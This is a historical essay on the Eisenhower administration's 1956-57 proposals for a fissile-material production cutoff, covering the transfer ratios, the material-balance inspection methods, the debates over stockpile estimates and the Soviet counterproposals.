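By the third row, the smaller side has lost half its stock and the larger side about a ninth. To keep the ratio at 5 to 1, the larger side would have had to give up 50 units to the smaller side's 10, a split of about 83 to 17.

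The choice among the splits that American officials considered makes little difference by comparison. After the smaller side has given 10 units, the ratio is 9.0 to 1 with equal shares, 8.9 with Stassen's 53 percent and 8.8 with the authorised 55 percent. All three would have greatly increased the larger side's relative advantage.

In favour of the formula, the larger side does give more, and the absolute gap between the stocks shrinks slightly, from 80 units to 78.7. The effect is also small if the transfers are small. When the smaller side has given only one unit, the ratio has risen from 5 to about 5.2. A great deal therefore depended on the total, and Stassen gave Zorin no figure for it. (American officials did name quantities in their offers of the 1960s.)

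The delegation knew that transfers could be hard on a small stock, and it wanted to protect Britain. In its May paper it wrote that governments might have to transfer only what they held above "certain minimums of material", and it called this a saving clause for Britain. Such a minimum might also have helped the Soviet Union, depending on where the governments set it, but Stassen did not mention one in his memorandum.

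### The account of past production

At first, American officials had not decided whether the cutoff would require governments to account for the material they already had. In December 1956 Edmund Gullion, a diplomat on the disarmament staff, listed as an open question whether governments would have to disclose their past stockpiles or let others verify them. According to Burr, Stassen's report of June 1956 had implied that they would.

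Lodge gave the public answer a month later. He considered an exact account of past production impossible, but he told the First Committee that once governments controlled new production, it should become easier to estimate earlier production "within a reasonable range of accuracy". Governments could then transfer "equitable and proportionate amounts" of the earlier material to peaceful use.

It was reasonable to expect that estimating existing stocks would become easier, because inspectors working inside a plant would learn how much it could produce and might be able to compare this with its operating records. An approximate figure would also have been enough to decide how much each side should transfer. If inspectors had misjudged a stock by 10 percent, one side would have given somewhat more or less than its fair share, whereas under a ban on all nuclear weapons the same error could have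 concealed an arsenal.

By May the Americans no longer needed even the approximate figure to begin the transfers. The delegation wanted the "initial agreement" to fix the ratio between American and Soviet contributions, before any inspector had entered a plant. The State Department added in June that transfers would start immediately after the cutoff. "Proportionate" now meant according to the agreed ratio, which did not have to match what each government had made. The supervisors would only have had to measure the material they received, much as they would have counted specific quantities of conventional weapons under Stassen's other proposal.

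The Americans did not plan to ask countries to declare their nuclear weapons either. Three months after the treaty took effect, governments were to exchange inventories of the military forces and armaments in the agreed inspection zones. Under the delegation's plan, these inventories would include the aircraft and other vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but not the weapons themselves.

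Governments would still have needed an account of past production if they had wanted to eliminate their nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations record, a speaker at the First Committee's next meeting after Lodge's speech asked whether the Soviet Union would destroy all its nuclear weapons just because the United States or Britain said its own were gone. The transfers would not have proved such a claim, because they would have shown only how much material a government had given up.

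## How could new production be inspected when old stocks could not be counted?

Inspectors could have verified a production cutoff without knowing how much fissile material a government already owned. They would have measured what was inside each plant on the cutoff date and tracked what it made afterwards, ignoring material that had left earlier. Officials who studied the problem in 1960 and 1961 thought that inspectors with enough access could notice a large diversion from a known plant, but they worried more about undeclared plants.

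### Why a plant is easier to check than a stockpile

A tonne of plutonium metal takes up only about 50 litres, roughly the volume of a car's fuel tank. No one would store it in a single block, because that would start a chain reaction, but a government could divide it among a few locked rooms anywhere in the country. By contrast, the United States built only three gaseous diffusion plants in the 1940s and 1950s, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) estimate that the plants' combined output peaked in the early 1960s at about 80 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, with a volume of about four cubic metres.

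Inspectors who visit declared stockpiles cannot rule out undeclared ones, but a plant has a limited number of gates and pipes through which material can enter or leave. By measuring everything that passes through them, inspectors can work out what the plant has made without knowing where the government keeps its older material.

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, made a similar argument about weapons factories. A long-range missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, so a government building missiles in secret would have to hide many stages of production at once, while inspectors needed to be reliable at only a few. New fissile material also has to pass through several stages, from the uranium mine to the enrichment plant or reactor. Inspectors who arrive after the material has been made can no longer catch it at any of these stages.

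Melman thought no inspection system could guarantee perfect compliance, but he called inspection workable if it made evasion extremely difficult. He thought the benefits of ending the arms race justified the remaining risk. Someone who expected less benefit from disarmament could accept his technical analysis and still find the risk too high.

### What Stassen offered to inspect

The inspection that Stassen offered Zorin in May 1957 left out older stockpiles but covered both the plants that made fissile material and the places that used it. The places of use mattered because plutonium could legally leave a plant as reactor fuel, and a government could later divert it to weapons.

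Stassen described a "comparatively simple inspection system" that would not amount to "management control" of either country's atomic industry. He may have wanted to distance his offer from the American plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous plants. He told Zorin that the accounting would be "adequately reliable" but gave no figure for its accuracy, and he left the design to technical experts.

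Experts still had much to work out about inspection. In June 1958 a British member of parliament, Philip Noel-Baker, asked how far Britain would accept the inspection system of the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for a cutoff. The Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, replied that the agency had not yet considered its methods (Hansard, 1958). According to Burr, the United States published no specific plan for verifying a cutoff until 25 June 1964, more than eight years after Eisenhower first offered Bulganin a cutoff.

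### Material balance accounting

The basic method, material balance accounting, resembles an audit of a warehouse:

1. Inspectors draw a boundary around a plant, or around one part of it.
2. They measure the fissile material inside at the start of a period.
3. During the period they measure everything that enters and leaves, including waste.
4. At the end they measure what is inside again, often after the operators have stopped the plant and cleaned out the equipment.
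5. They compare the amount that should be there with the amount they find.

The calculation in the last step is:

inventory difference = starting amount + inputs − outputs − final amount

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 1,000 and sends out 985. It should have 65 kilograms left. If inspectors find 57, the inventory difference is 8 kilograms.

Those 8 kilograms may not be missing. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, and operators often have to estimate how much they have lost in waste. So even a plant where nothing has been stolen will rarely show a difference of exactly zero. Inspectors have to decide how large a difference justifies an alarm. A lower threshold catches more thefts but also produces more false accusations.

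Suppose the measurement errors at this plant have a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, or half a percent of the annual input. If inspectors raise the alarm at anything over 8.2 kilograms, chance alone will set it off about one year in twenty. The chance of catching a diversion then depends on its size:

| Plutonium diverted in a year | Share of annual input | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
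| None | 0 | 5% |
| 2.5 kg | 0.25% | 13% |
| 5 kg | 0.5% | 26% |
| 10 kg | 1% | 64% |
| 20 kg | 2% | 99% |

A government that diverts 5 kilograms in a single year will probably escape detection. If it diverts that much every year, inspectors can add up their annual results. Random errors partly cancel out, so over nine years the standard deviation of the combined error grows only to 15 kilograms, while the missing total grows to 45. With the same rule for false alarms, the chance of detection over the nine years is about 91 percent.

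This only works if the errors are random. A scale that reads half a percent too low on everything leaving the plant will create a false loss of about 5 kilograms every year, which will look in the accounts just like slow, steady theft. Inspectors therefore need to calibrate the instruments themselves. They also need to take their own measurements, because an operator could hide a diversion by understating what came in or overstating what went out.

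Enrichment plants need particular care because they split uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, known as tails. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of it and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, it can make 4.58 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the operator claims to have left 0.35 percent in the tails, the declared output falls to 4.03 kilograms. Overstating the tails figure by 0.05 percentage points would therefore hide 12 percent of the product. Inspectors can catch this by sampling the tails, but not just by weighing the uranium that enters and the product that leaves.

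### The estimates of 1960 and 1961

Before a summit planned for May 1960, Eisenhower asked Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, to lead a study of arms control. An annex to Coolidge's report dealt with the cutoff. According to Burr, the study recommended material balance accounting together with physical controls and surveillance of the production process. It put the odds of detecting diverted material as good above 1 percent of annual production and poor below it.

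American production of weapon-grade uranium peaked at 80 tonnes a year. One percent of that would have been 800 kilograms, enough for about 12 bombs of the Hiroshima type, or about 30 if a better design needed 25 kilograms each. Another 30 warheads a year would have added little to the thousands the United States had, but would have given a country with none an arsenal.

According to the annex, nearly 370 staff would have to monitor the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, alone to have reasonable grounds for suspicion if 0.5 percent went missing. Coolidge's staff cited an estimate that a worldwide system would need 13,000 people by 1968, including 3,000 scientists and technicians.

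In the main report, which accompanies the *Letter From Gates to Herter*, Coolidge was less optimistic than Stassen had been. He wrote that inspecting declared plants appeared feasible only if the Soviet government let inspectors "share in the management of the plant", which was close to what Stassen had told Zorin he did not want. Coolidge hoped that further study would produce a simpler method. He also opposed negotiating a cutoff at the time because the United States might need its full production for several more years, so he had less reason than Stassen to play down the difficulties. But the staffing figures support him to some extent, since several hundred outsiders watching one plant would find it hard to stay out of the operators' way.

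In 1961 a panel under James Perkins studied the cutoff for the US Disarmament Administration, a new branch of the State Department. Its *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff* estimated that inspecting the Soviet Union would take about 450 technical staff, 350 of them inside the country, and cost about $10 million a year. Inspecting the United States and Britain as well would roughly triple the staff and the cost. The panel thought that this system, with the help of a strong American intelligence effort, should give high confidence that Soviet evasion could not exceed about 2 percent a year of the Soviet stockpile in 1963, the assumed year of the cutoff.

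Perkins therefore wanted about as many inspectors for the entire Soviet Union as Coolidge wanted for one plant. The 13,000 covered the whole world and included many people who were not technicians, which explains some of the gap between their totals. But the panel also accepted much larger losses, because it considered the military risk relatively small. If a government's stockpile equals five years of its production, 2 percent of the stockpile is 10 percent of a year's production, or twenty times the 0.5 percent that Coolidge's staff had in mind for Oak Ridge.

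General Loper, a member of the panel, had argued in 1955 that nobody could verify abolition. That view was consistent with thinking that inspectors could control future production well enough, because a cutoff could tolerate a larger error than abolition could.

### Secret plants and other gaps

Accounting at known plants does not reveal secret ones. The Perkins panel called a high degree of access to suspected secret sites "indispensable" and wanted inspectors to have the right to a limited number of inspections that the host government could not refuse. This was a lot to ask of the Soviet Union, and of the United States, which would have had to open its own sites in return.

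Diffusion plants were too large to hide easily, but by 1960 engineers were improving another method, the gas centrifuge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine is small, and a centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than a diffusion plant. Coolidge mentioned a recent German improvement to the process as a reason to take secret plants seriously. The annex, which Burr quotes, described centrifuge plants as "easier to conceal than diffusion plants". In February 1960 American officials met to discuss how centrifuges would affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

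The case for inspecting production rather than stocks therefore depended partly on the technology of the 1950s. Small, efficient plants make finding new production more like finding old stocks, because inspectors have to search a whole country for plants they may not recognise from outside.

A government could also cheat at declared sites. Coolidge's annex noted that it might make plutonium in reactors built to propel ships, or deliberately disturb a plant's operations so that inspectors could no longer tell what was normal. Coolidge added in the main report that enough plutonium could be diverted from a large programme of nuclear power stations to make a significant number of warheads. A cutoff that allowed peaceful production would have given inspectors more to watch each year.

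In March 1958 Philip Farley, a State Department official, considered a simpler alternative. Governments could stop all production, even for peaceful purposes, and meet peaceful needs from existing stocks or dismantled weapons. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the known plants were idle, and any new material would be evidence of cheating. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that peaceful programmes would need most of the American plants to keep running.

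Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, raised a related problem. It was an important ingredient of many American weapons, and half of any stock decays in about twelve years. Governments that wanted to keep such weapons working would have had to go on making tritium, in the same kinds of reactor that make plutonium. The Perkins panel assumed that an agreement would allow enough tritium production to maintain existing stocks, and gave its inspectors the job of monitoring that production. A reactor could therefore have kept working for the weapons programme after the cutoff, and inspectors would have needed to check that it was not also supplying new plutonium.

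In the plan it published in 1964, the United States tried to limit how much inspectors would see. They would have stayed outside the enrichment plants and measured the electricity and uranium going in and the declared product coming out. Reactors would have had IAEA inspections or similar ones, and inspectors would have had complete access to the plants that separate plutonium. They could also have made a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites.

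Keeping inspectors outside the enrichment plants would have protected the plants' design. Electricity use gives a useful upper limit on what a diffusion plant can produce, but the estimate can be wrong if inspectors do not know how efficiently the plant runs. By 1968, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, was no longer sure that the plan was adequate.

Later experience with plutonium plants supports some of this caution. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that in 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a state to make a first bomb. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and inspectors can measure this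 to within 1 percent, their error is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. An error that large is a serious failure when the aim is to stop a country from getting its first bomb, but it would have mattered much less in a cutoff between countries that already had thousands.

### Errors in the old stock and losses from new production

Suppose outsiders estimate that a government has 100 tonnes of fissile material, but the estimate could be wrong by 20 percent. The government could then have 20 tonnes that outsiders don't know about. Suppose also that its plants make 10 tonnes a year. If the government secretly diverted 1 percent of this production after inspections began, it would gain 0.1 tonnes a year and take 200 years to accumulate another 20 tonnes.

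That figure is too reassuring, because it covers only diversion from known plants, at the limit of what Coolidge's staff thought inspectors could detect. The Perkins panel estimated that at most 2 percent of the stockpile might escape its inspection system each year, which is 2 tonnes in this example. A government that obtained that much every year would match the 20-tonne error in ten years, though the panel did not expect any government to manage this. Still, how much the old stock matters compared with new production depends heavily on whether inspectors can find secret plants.

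On either figure, uncertainty about the old stock would not have been a reason to reject the cutoff. The 20 tonnes would have been there with or without an agreement, and without one the government could have added another 10 tonnes every year. A hidden fifth of the stockpile would also have made little difference between two governments that could each destroy the other's cities many times over.

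Delay was a bigger problem than diversion, because every year of production without inspectors adds to the stock that outsiders have to estimate. If they can estimate new production no better than old, each year adds 2 tonnes to the possible error. In this example, Stassen's 21-month postponement of the cutoff would add 3.5 tonnes of uncertainty, as much as 35 years of diversion at 0.1 tonnes a year.

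Errors in counting old stocks become important again when governments start to reduce those stocks. Suppose a government declares 100 tonnes but has 120. If it cuts its declared stock to 50 tonnes, it still has 70, or 1.4 times the declared amount. At a declared 20 tonnes it has 40, or twice the declared amount. At a declared zero it still has 20 tonnes, while a rival that told the truth has none.

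Coolidge made the same point about missiles, that a few hidden ones might not be dangerous when both sides had many but could be very dangerous when both had few. He thought that if the United States had given up its nuclear missiles, fewer than 100 Soviet ones with powerful warheads would put it at the Soviet Union's mercy. At 6 kilograms of plutonium each, 100 warheads would need 600 kilograms, so inspectors would have to know the size of a 100-tonne stock to within 0.6 percent to rule out a hidden force that large.

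The Perkins panel applied similar reasoning to other countries. It expected production by China and others to be relatively small over the next decade and to pose no direct danger to the United States or the Soviet Union, as long as neither reduced its own remaining stockpile. Governments therefore could not safely cut their stockpiles below a certain level, both because old stocks were uncertain and because some countries were outside the agreement.

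### Reconstructing past production

Lodge predicted that past production would become easier to estimate. Governments and scientists have since learned a good deal about how accurate such estimates can be.

The US Department of Energy has published histories of the country's production. In its plutonium account, which runs to 2009, the department reported that the United States had made or acquired about 112 tonnes, with an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. For highly enriched uranium, its account to 1996 shows production of about 1,045 tonnes and a difference of 3.2 tonnes. These differences are about 2 percent and 0.3 percent of the totals, but 2.4 tonnes of plutonium is enough for 400 Nagasaki-type bombs.

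There is no good reason to think anyone stole this material. Much of the difference probably comes from poor early measurements, estimates of waste, and material left in equipment. But the department had access to all its own records and staff and had no motive to deceive itself, whereas a foreign inspector would have to work from records that the inspected government had kept and perhaps edited.

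Scientists can check the records against physical traces of production left in old plants, a method called nuclear archaeology. Many plutonium reactors contain graphite blocks that slow neutrons down. The neutrons that make plutonium also change trace impurities in the graphite, such as boron. By measuring these impurities in samples, scientists can calculate how many neutrons passed through the reactor and thus roughly how much plutonium it made in its lifetime. When scientists tested the method on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales, the result closely matched the operating records.

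The method is less well developed for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite, such as the American ones at Savannah River. Past production at enrichment plants is harder still to check, though the tails can provide evidence if the operator has kept them and not fed them back through the plant. None of these techniques can show where the material went after it was made. If inspectors establish that a reactor produced 10 tonnes and the government can show them only 9, they have to decide whether to believe the government's explanation for the missing tonne.

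South Africa is the most encouraging case. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then tried to establish whether it had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Their first calculations for the enrichment plant suggested a discrepancy, but after studying the plant's operating records and its tails (the depleted uranium left over from enrichment), they concluded that the declared material was consistent with what the plant could have made.

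The conditions were unusually good because South Africa had made its weapons material at one small plant, the records survived, and the government wanted the inspectors to believe it. The total was also only several hundred kilograms. A 5 percent error on 500 kilograms is 25 kilograms, less than half of what the Hiroshima bomb contained. The same percentage error on 100 tonnes of plutonium is 5 tonnes, enough for more than 800 Nagasaki-type bombs.

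## Why did Washington want a production cutoff?

The Americans who favoured a cutoff hoped to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, and to keep the Soviet arsenal small while the American one was already large. They also expected inspectors to learn a lot about the Soviet Union, and they wanted to impress public opinion abroad. The Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission doubted that the United States could safely stop so soon. Eisenhower sided with the supporters in principle but attached many of the conditions the doubters wanted.

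Eisenhower also had a financial reason. According to the Eisenhower Library's record, he told his advisers in September 1956 that the country had to find an alternative to endless stockpiling, if only for the sake of the economy. His Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, was worried about rising spending and foreign claims on American gold. But a cutoff might have saved less than Eisenhower hoped, because the plants could have kept running for peaceful purposes.

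### The "dangerous peak"

In Burr's account of the September meeting, Eisenhower and others believed that a cutoff would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". Stassen had promised the same to the Soviet Union and Britain in his draft on transfers, so his colleagues could conclude from the phrase only that the United States would stay armed, not that it would stay ahead, though it was well ahead at the time.

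Gullion made the argument about the Soviet side in his position paper of 5 December 1956. He thought a cutoff would check Soviet weapons development before it reached a "dangerous peak". To judge how close that peak was, officials needed to know how much fissile material the Soviet Union had, and their estimates were very uncertain. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, which American intelligence agencies completed in November 1957, gives these figures for Soviet material available for weapons:

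| | Mid-1957 | Range for mid-1957 | Mid-1960 | Mid-1962 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium-235 | 17,500 kg | 8,750–35,000 kg | 56,000 kg | 101,000 kg |
| Plutonium equivalent | 5,500 kg | 2,750–8,250 kg | 12,400 kg | 18,300 kg |

The agencies said the true figures for 1957 were probably within these ranges, but that they could give no meaningful range for later years. Some officials thought the Soviet Union had much less. In March 1957, in an annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), the Director of Naval Intelligence dissented from an earlier estimate. For planning, he preferred a uranium-235 figure more than 50 percent below that estimate's central figure, which put it below the bottom of the estimate's range.

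The central projections support Gullion's case for acting quickly. A cutoff on 1 July 1957, Stassen's first date, would have left the Soviet Union with about 17.5 tonnes of uranium-235. By 1 April 1959, the date he gave Zorin, it would have had 35 to 40 tonnes, interpolating between the agencies' figures. By mid-1962 it would have had nearly six times as much as in 1957. Each time the Americans postponed the cutoff, they therefore gave up much of the benefit of limiting the Soviet stockpile.

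The projected growth was plausible. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises a later American estimate that the Soviet Union had probably obtained about 130,000 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1960, more than it needed for making fissile material. A shortage of ore would therefore not have limited production as a cutoff would. The Soviet Union also had two known diffusion plants and probably a third near Lake Baikal.

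A smaller stock would also have restricted what the Soviet armed forces could do. The agencies expected the supply of fissile material to limit many Soviet military programmes, including missile warhead production, until at least 1962. After a cutoff, the Soviet government would have had to divide a fixed amount of material among bombers, missiles and air defence.

But if by a dangerous peak Gullion meant the ability to do terrible damage to the United States, the Soviet Union was arguably close to it already. In the same estimate, the agencies wrote that Soviet leaders were probably confident that their nuclear forces would deter the United States from starting a general war except under extreme provocation. A cutoff could have kept the Soviet arsenal from growing much larger, but it would have left that deterrent in place.

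The better argument for a cutoff was that additional Soviet weapons could destroy additional American cities, however many weapons the United States had. The United States did not need a cutoff to protect its lead in the short run. Without an agreement, the ratio of American to Soviet warheads rose from about 8 to 1 in 1957 to nearly 12 to 1 in 1960, so an official who cared only about the ratio would have done better to keep producing for those three years.

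### Inspectors in the Soviet Union

Stassen wanted inspection for its own sake as well as to enforce an agreement. On 26 January 1956 he told the National Security Council that the United States should make no disarmament agreement unless the Soviet bloc was "opened up", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He proposed a force of 30,000 to 40,000 inspectors, mainly to prevent a surprise attack. The United States would agree to a cutoff perhaps two years after the Soviet Union accepted aerial inspection.

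Dulles predicted that the Soviet Union would never accept inspection on this scale. He wanted to look into inspecting bombers, missiles and submarines instead, which perhaps 1,000 inspectors could do. Defense Secretary Wilson thought far fewer than 30,000 inspectors might be enough if they could move freely.

By April 1957 Stassen was seeking a more limited agreement, but he told Dulles that it could still begin to open up the Soviet Union. The State Department's record of their meeting shows that he listed this as one of four American aims, along with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, reducing the danger of surprise attack and preparing for negotiations on political disputes.

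The Soviet government regarded its secrecy as an asset, so anything American inspectors learned beyond what they needed for the cutoff would have benefited the United States at the Soviet Union's expense. Stassen was aware of this, and said in April that Soviet leaders seemed unsure how much inspection they could accept and how it would affect their system.

The following month he offered Zorin a "comparatively simple" inspection system. The Soviets might have accepted inspectors who stayed at the known plants, but those inspectors would have seen very little of the country. They would have seen more if they could also visit suspected secret sites, and in 1960 Eisenhower still gave this kind of broad access as a reason for a cutoff. A less intrusive system would have produced less intelligence, but the Americans tended to describe a simple system to the Soviet delegation and a large intelligence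 benefit to each other.

### The fourth-country problem

Officials called the next country to get nuclear weapons "the fourth country", because three already had them. In April 1957 Stassen passed on a warning from Moch, the French delegate, that France would be ready to test a weapon within two years. Unless governments took definite action at least six months before then, nothing could stop France from developing a weapons programme. Germany would then insist on making its own weapons, and many other countries would almost inevitably follow.

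Eisenhower had a similar worry. He told his advisers in September 1956 that countries would be extremely hard to stop once they decided to build nuclear weapons, because they would want more and more of them for attack and defence. Gullion listed preventing the "proliferation of nuclear weapons in unpredictable circumstances" as one benefit of a cutoff.

For Stassen, the main benefit of a cutoff was persuading the fourth countries to sign the treaty and stay out of nuclear weapons production. He told Dulles that he did not think any first step would greatly reduce the nuclear capability of the United States or the Soviet Union.

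Under the cutoff, the countries without nuclear weapons would give up the most, while the three nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Stassen recognised that these terms were not yet attractive enough, so he wanted to add a halt to nuclear tests and a limit on new weapons made from existing material. If the nuclear powers did not keep their commitments, the other countries could use an escape clause.

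Strauss was sceptical. He said that France and any number of other countries could quickly build an old-fashioned gun-type weapon without testing it, "provided the material was available". A gun-type weapon fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and its design is so simple that the United States used one on Hiroshima without a full test. This was a good argument against relying on a test ban, but a weaker one against the cutoff, which was supposed to make the material unavailable. It also didn't fit France very well, because France was making plutonium, which does not work in a gun-type weapon. (Plutonium releases too many stray neutrons, which would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together.)

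Stassen replied that a country would gain little from a few crude weapons and would run a large risk of being caught. He thought that no other country would stay out if France and Germany joined, which was too optimistic. Radford had warned in September that production and testing might move to China. Stassen said his report had considered applying the plan there, but China had no seat at the London talks, and the United States did not recognise its government. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

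Gullion also considered British approval essential and thought the United States might have to compensate Britain from American weapons stocks. A cutoff meant to discourage other countries from starting nuclear arsenals might therefore have required the United States to enlarge Britain's.

Even so, Dulles found this part of the case most persuasive. He said in April that steps towards solving the fourth-country problem would justify some risk, even without a substantial disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union. He also thought the two governments had common ground here, because Stassen had reported that Soviet officials feared that some "irresponsible" nuclear power might draw them into a war with the United States.

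### The case against stopping

Radford's main argument was about war plans. In September 1956 he told Eisenhower that the size of the stockpile had a vital bearing on whether the United States would win a global war, and that the country needed large stocks of weapons at bases all over the world. If the country stopped stockpiling within the next two years, he said, the Joint Chiefs would have to revise all their plans. Strauss also wanted at least two more years. Eisenhower disapproved and said they had to find some other way.

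Taken literally, this objection was to the date. Two years from September 1956 was September 1958, and the cutoff date that Stassen later gave Zorin was about seven months after that, so the delays had largely met the objection. But military planners could always find new uses for more material. When Coolidge studied the cutoff in 1960, the United States had more than three times as many warheads as in 1957, and he still thought the country might need its full production for several more years.

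Humphrey had a broader objection. At the January 1956 meeting he called nuclear weapons the "one great advantage" of the United States over the Soviet Union. He said the United States could not limit them while Soviet conventional forces were unlimited, because Soviet troops would then overrun Western Europe. The cutoff partly met this objection by leaving existing weapons in place. The *Department of State Position Paper* shows that in June 1957 officials also kept the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that a country could not otherwise repel.

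The Joint Chiefs also feared that a disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union would put the United States at a disadvantage. In May 1954 they had called it "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement that did not seriously harm American security, according to the State Department's *Negotiations with the Soviet Bloc*. In January 1956 Radford argued that the Soviet Union would break any agreement when it suited it, while American allies would press the United States to keep its word. He thought this had happened with the Korean armistice.

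An escape clause would not fully answer him, because a government can have the right to leave an agreement and still find it politically impossible to do so. Wilson raised a related problem. He thought his colleagues were too preoccupied with inspection and should work out what they would do if inspectors caught the Soviet Union cheating. The June 1957 paper made every obligation conditional on the inspection system continuing to work, which gave the United States grounds for leaving but did not make leaving politically easier.

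A cutoff would have been easier to reverse than many other kinds of disarmament. Because the plants could have kept running for peaceful use, the United States could have resumed making weapons material fairly quickly. The Soviet Union could have done the same, so inspectors would have had to detect and report a violation promptly.

Wilson defended the Joint Chiefs against the charge of obstruction. They had previously insisted that any disarmament plan must "enhance" American security, and now asked only that it "must not diminish" it. This was a real concession, since two rivals can agree much more easily if neither has to come out ahead. But the Chiefs still opposed any cut in forces until the inspection system had proved itself. *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, a chapter on Stassen's work that year, recounts that he called his January plan a compromise, while Dulles and the Joint Chiefs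 complained that they saw no evidence of one.

The Atomic Energy Commission's objection to Stassen's transfers, which McCool recorded, also concerned the stockpile. The narrower wording the Commission had sponsored for the March 1956 letter would have let the United States keep all the fissile material it had already made.

Strauss also questioned in September whether the United States could ever stop testing, since tests could reveal whether stockpiled material was deteriorating. This made it harder to accept the test halt that Stassen wanted to offer alongside the cutoff. The cutoff itself added to the need for tests, because a country that could not replace its weapons with newly made material would have more reason to check that the old ones worked.

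### Did the Americans expect the Soviet Union to accept?

Dulles did not want a cutoff, at least at first. He told the Council in January 1956 that disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations rather than actual disarmament proposals". He saw no prospect of real disarmament until the Soviet Union showed good faith, but he thought the United States would be isolated if it did not seem to strive for disarmament. Stassen replied that the best propaganda would be proposals the United States was prepared to carry out.

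Eisenhower wanted some of both. He refused to give Stassen's plan even conditional approval and asked for a draft speech to test how allies and the public would react. But he told the Council that the United States was piling up weapons because it did not know what else to do, and that they would never make it safe. About five weeks later he offered Bulganin a cutoff.

Even Stassen had not asked for a firm commitment. One of his conditions in January was that if the Soviet Union accepted the American position, the United States should take another "hard look" before going ahead. That condition meant the proposal was not an offer in the ordinary sense, though Stassen may have included it to win over his colleagues.

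In September Radford complained that the Joint Chiefs could not plan properly under such a policy. Eisenhower told him to assume there would be no agreement. He said the United States should nevertheless take the lead, because doing so was psychologically important and because nobody could rule out an opening. He recalled that an agreement on Austria had seemed hopeless only a week before the Soviet Union suddenly accepted Austrian independence.

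On 15 May 1957, during the London talks, Eisenhower approved the Atomic Energy Commission's fissile material and weapons programme for the following year, as Goodpaster's memorandum shows. This is only weak evidence that the Americans were insincere, because they had always said that production would continue until inspection was working.

Burr concludes that cutoff proposals were integral to Cold War propaganda, and that neither side's leaders let diplomacy override their military plans. He thinks this made the proposals largely non-negotiable, whatever their merits. He quotes a CIA comment from 1958 that new State Department proposals should convince most allies and uncommitted countries that the United States wanted a reasonable solution. The agency also suggested briefly halting production unilaterally to "put pressure" on Moscow.

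Other historians take Eisenhower's intentions more seriously. In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007), Benjamin Greene argues that Eisenhower genuinely wanted a test ban, but that the advice he received, particularly from Strauss and scientists close to him, held him back. Greene writes about testing, but the September 1956 meeting fits the same pattern. Eisenhower overruled Radford on whether to pursue a cutoff, then accepted conditions that made one harder to get.

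Propaganda does not fully explain Washington's interest in a cutoff by the spring of 1957. Dulles, who had been the most open about the public relations motive, was now willing to take risks to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues were also arguing in private about details that would have mattered little if they had only wanted propaganda, such as how much material was in the weapons pipeline. The terms also favoured the United States enough to give it good reason to carry them out. Eisenhower could have wanted a cutoff on those terms while doubting that the Soviet Union would agree to them.

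The Joint Chiefs' later position is harder to interpret. General Nathan Twining, who succeeded Radford as their chairman in August 1957, wrote a memorandum on their behalf that called it "fallacious" to assume the United States would keep its nuclear superiority. He also objected to ending tests without ending the production of weapons material, and he repeated that demand in 1958, as the *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* shows. The Joint Chiefs may have come to see the value of stopping production while the United States was ahead. But according to Lay's memorandum, they had also recommended keeping to the principles of the August 1957 package. The Soviet Union had already rejected that package, so insisting on a cutoff was also a way to keep testing.

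## Why did the talks end without one?

The Soviet Union rejected the cutoff. It would stop making fissile material for weapons only if governments also destroyed the weapons they had, and it did not want inspectors in its plants. Britain and France backed the cutoff in public, though it would have cut short their own weapons programmes. By August the Western governments had tied the cutoff to so many other measures that the Subcommittee could not reach a smaller agreement.

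### The Soviet alternative

Unlike the Americans, the Soviet government wanted to deal with production and stocks together. Its plan of 18 March 1957, which it described to China four days later in a private memorandum (Soviet Government, 1957), had two stages. Governments would first promise not to use nuclear weapons or station them abroad. In 1959 they would stop making the weapons and destroy their stocks.

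In April the Soviet delegation seemed to become more flexible. According to the State Department record, Stassen told Dulles on 20 April that the delegation had indicated a first agreement need not eliminate all nuclear weapons or close foreign bases. On 30 April it proposed a more limited plan, which Zorin later called a minimum programme of partial measures.

Zorin still wanted limits on the use of nuclear weapons. According to Stassen's report to Washington, Zorin told him on 16 April that governments should start with a "solemn obligation" not to use them, or at least agree on some restrictions. Zorin recommended a Soviet formula of May 1955, under which a state could use nuclear weapons against an aggressor only if the UN Security Council authorized it. Stassen objected that any permanent member could veto this. A state could then start a conventional war, confident that a veto would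 protect it from nuclear weapons.

In his May memorandum, Stassen proposed a different rule. A state could use nuclear weapons in self-defence against a nuclear attack, or against an attack too large to feasibly repel without them. Each state would judge for itself whether an attack met these conditions. Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, complained in October that an aggressor could always claim to be defending itself.

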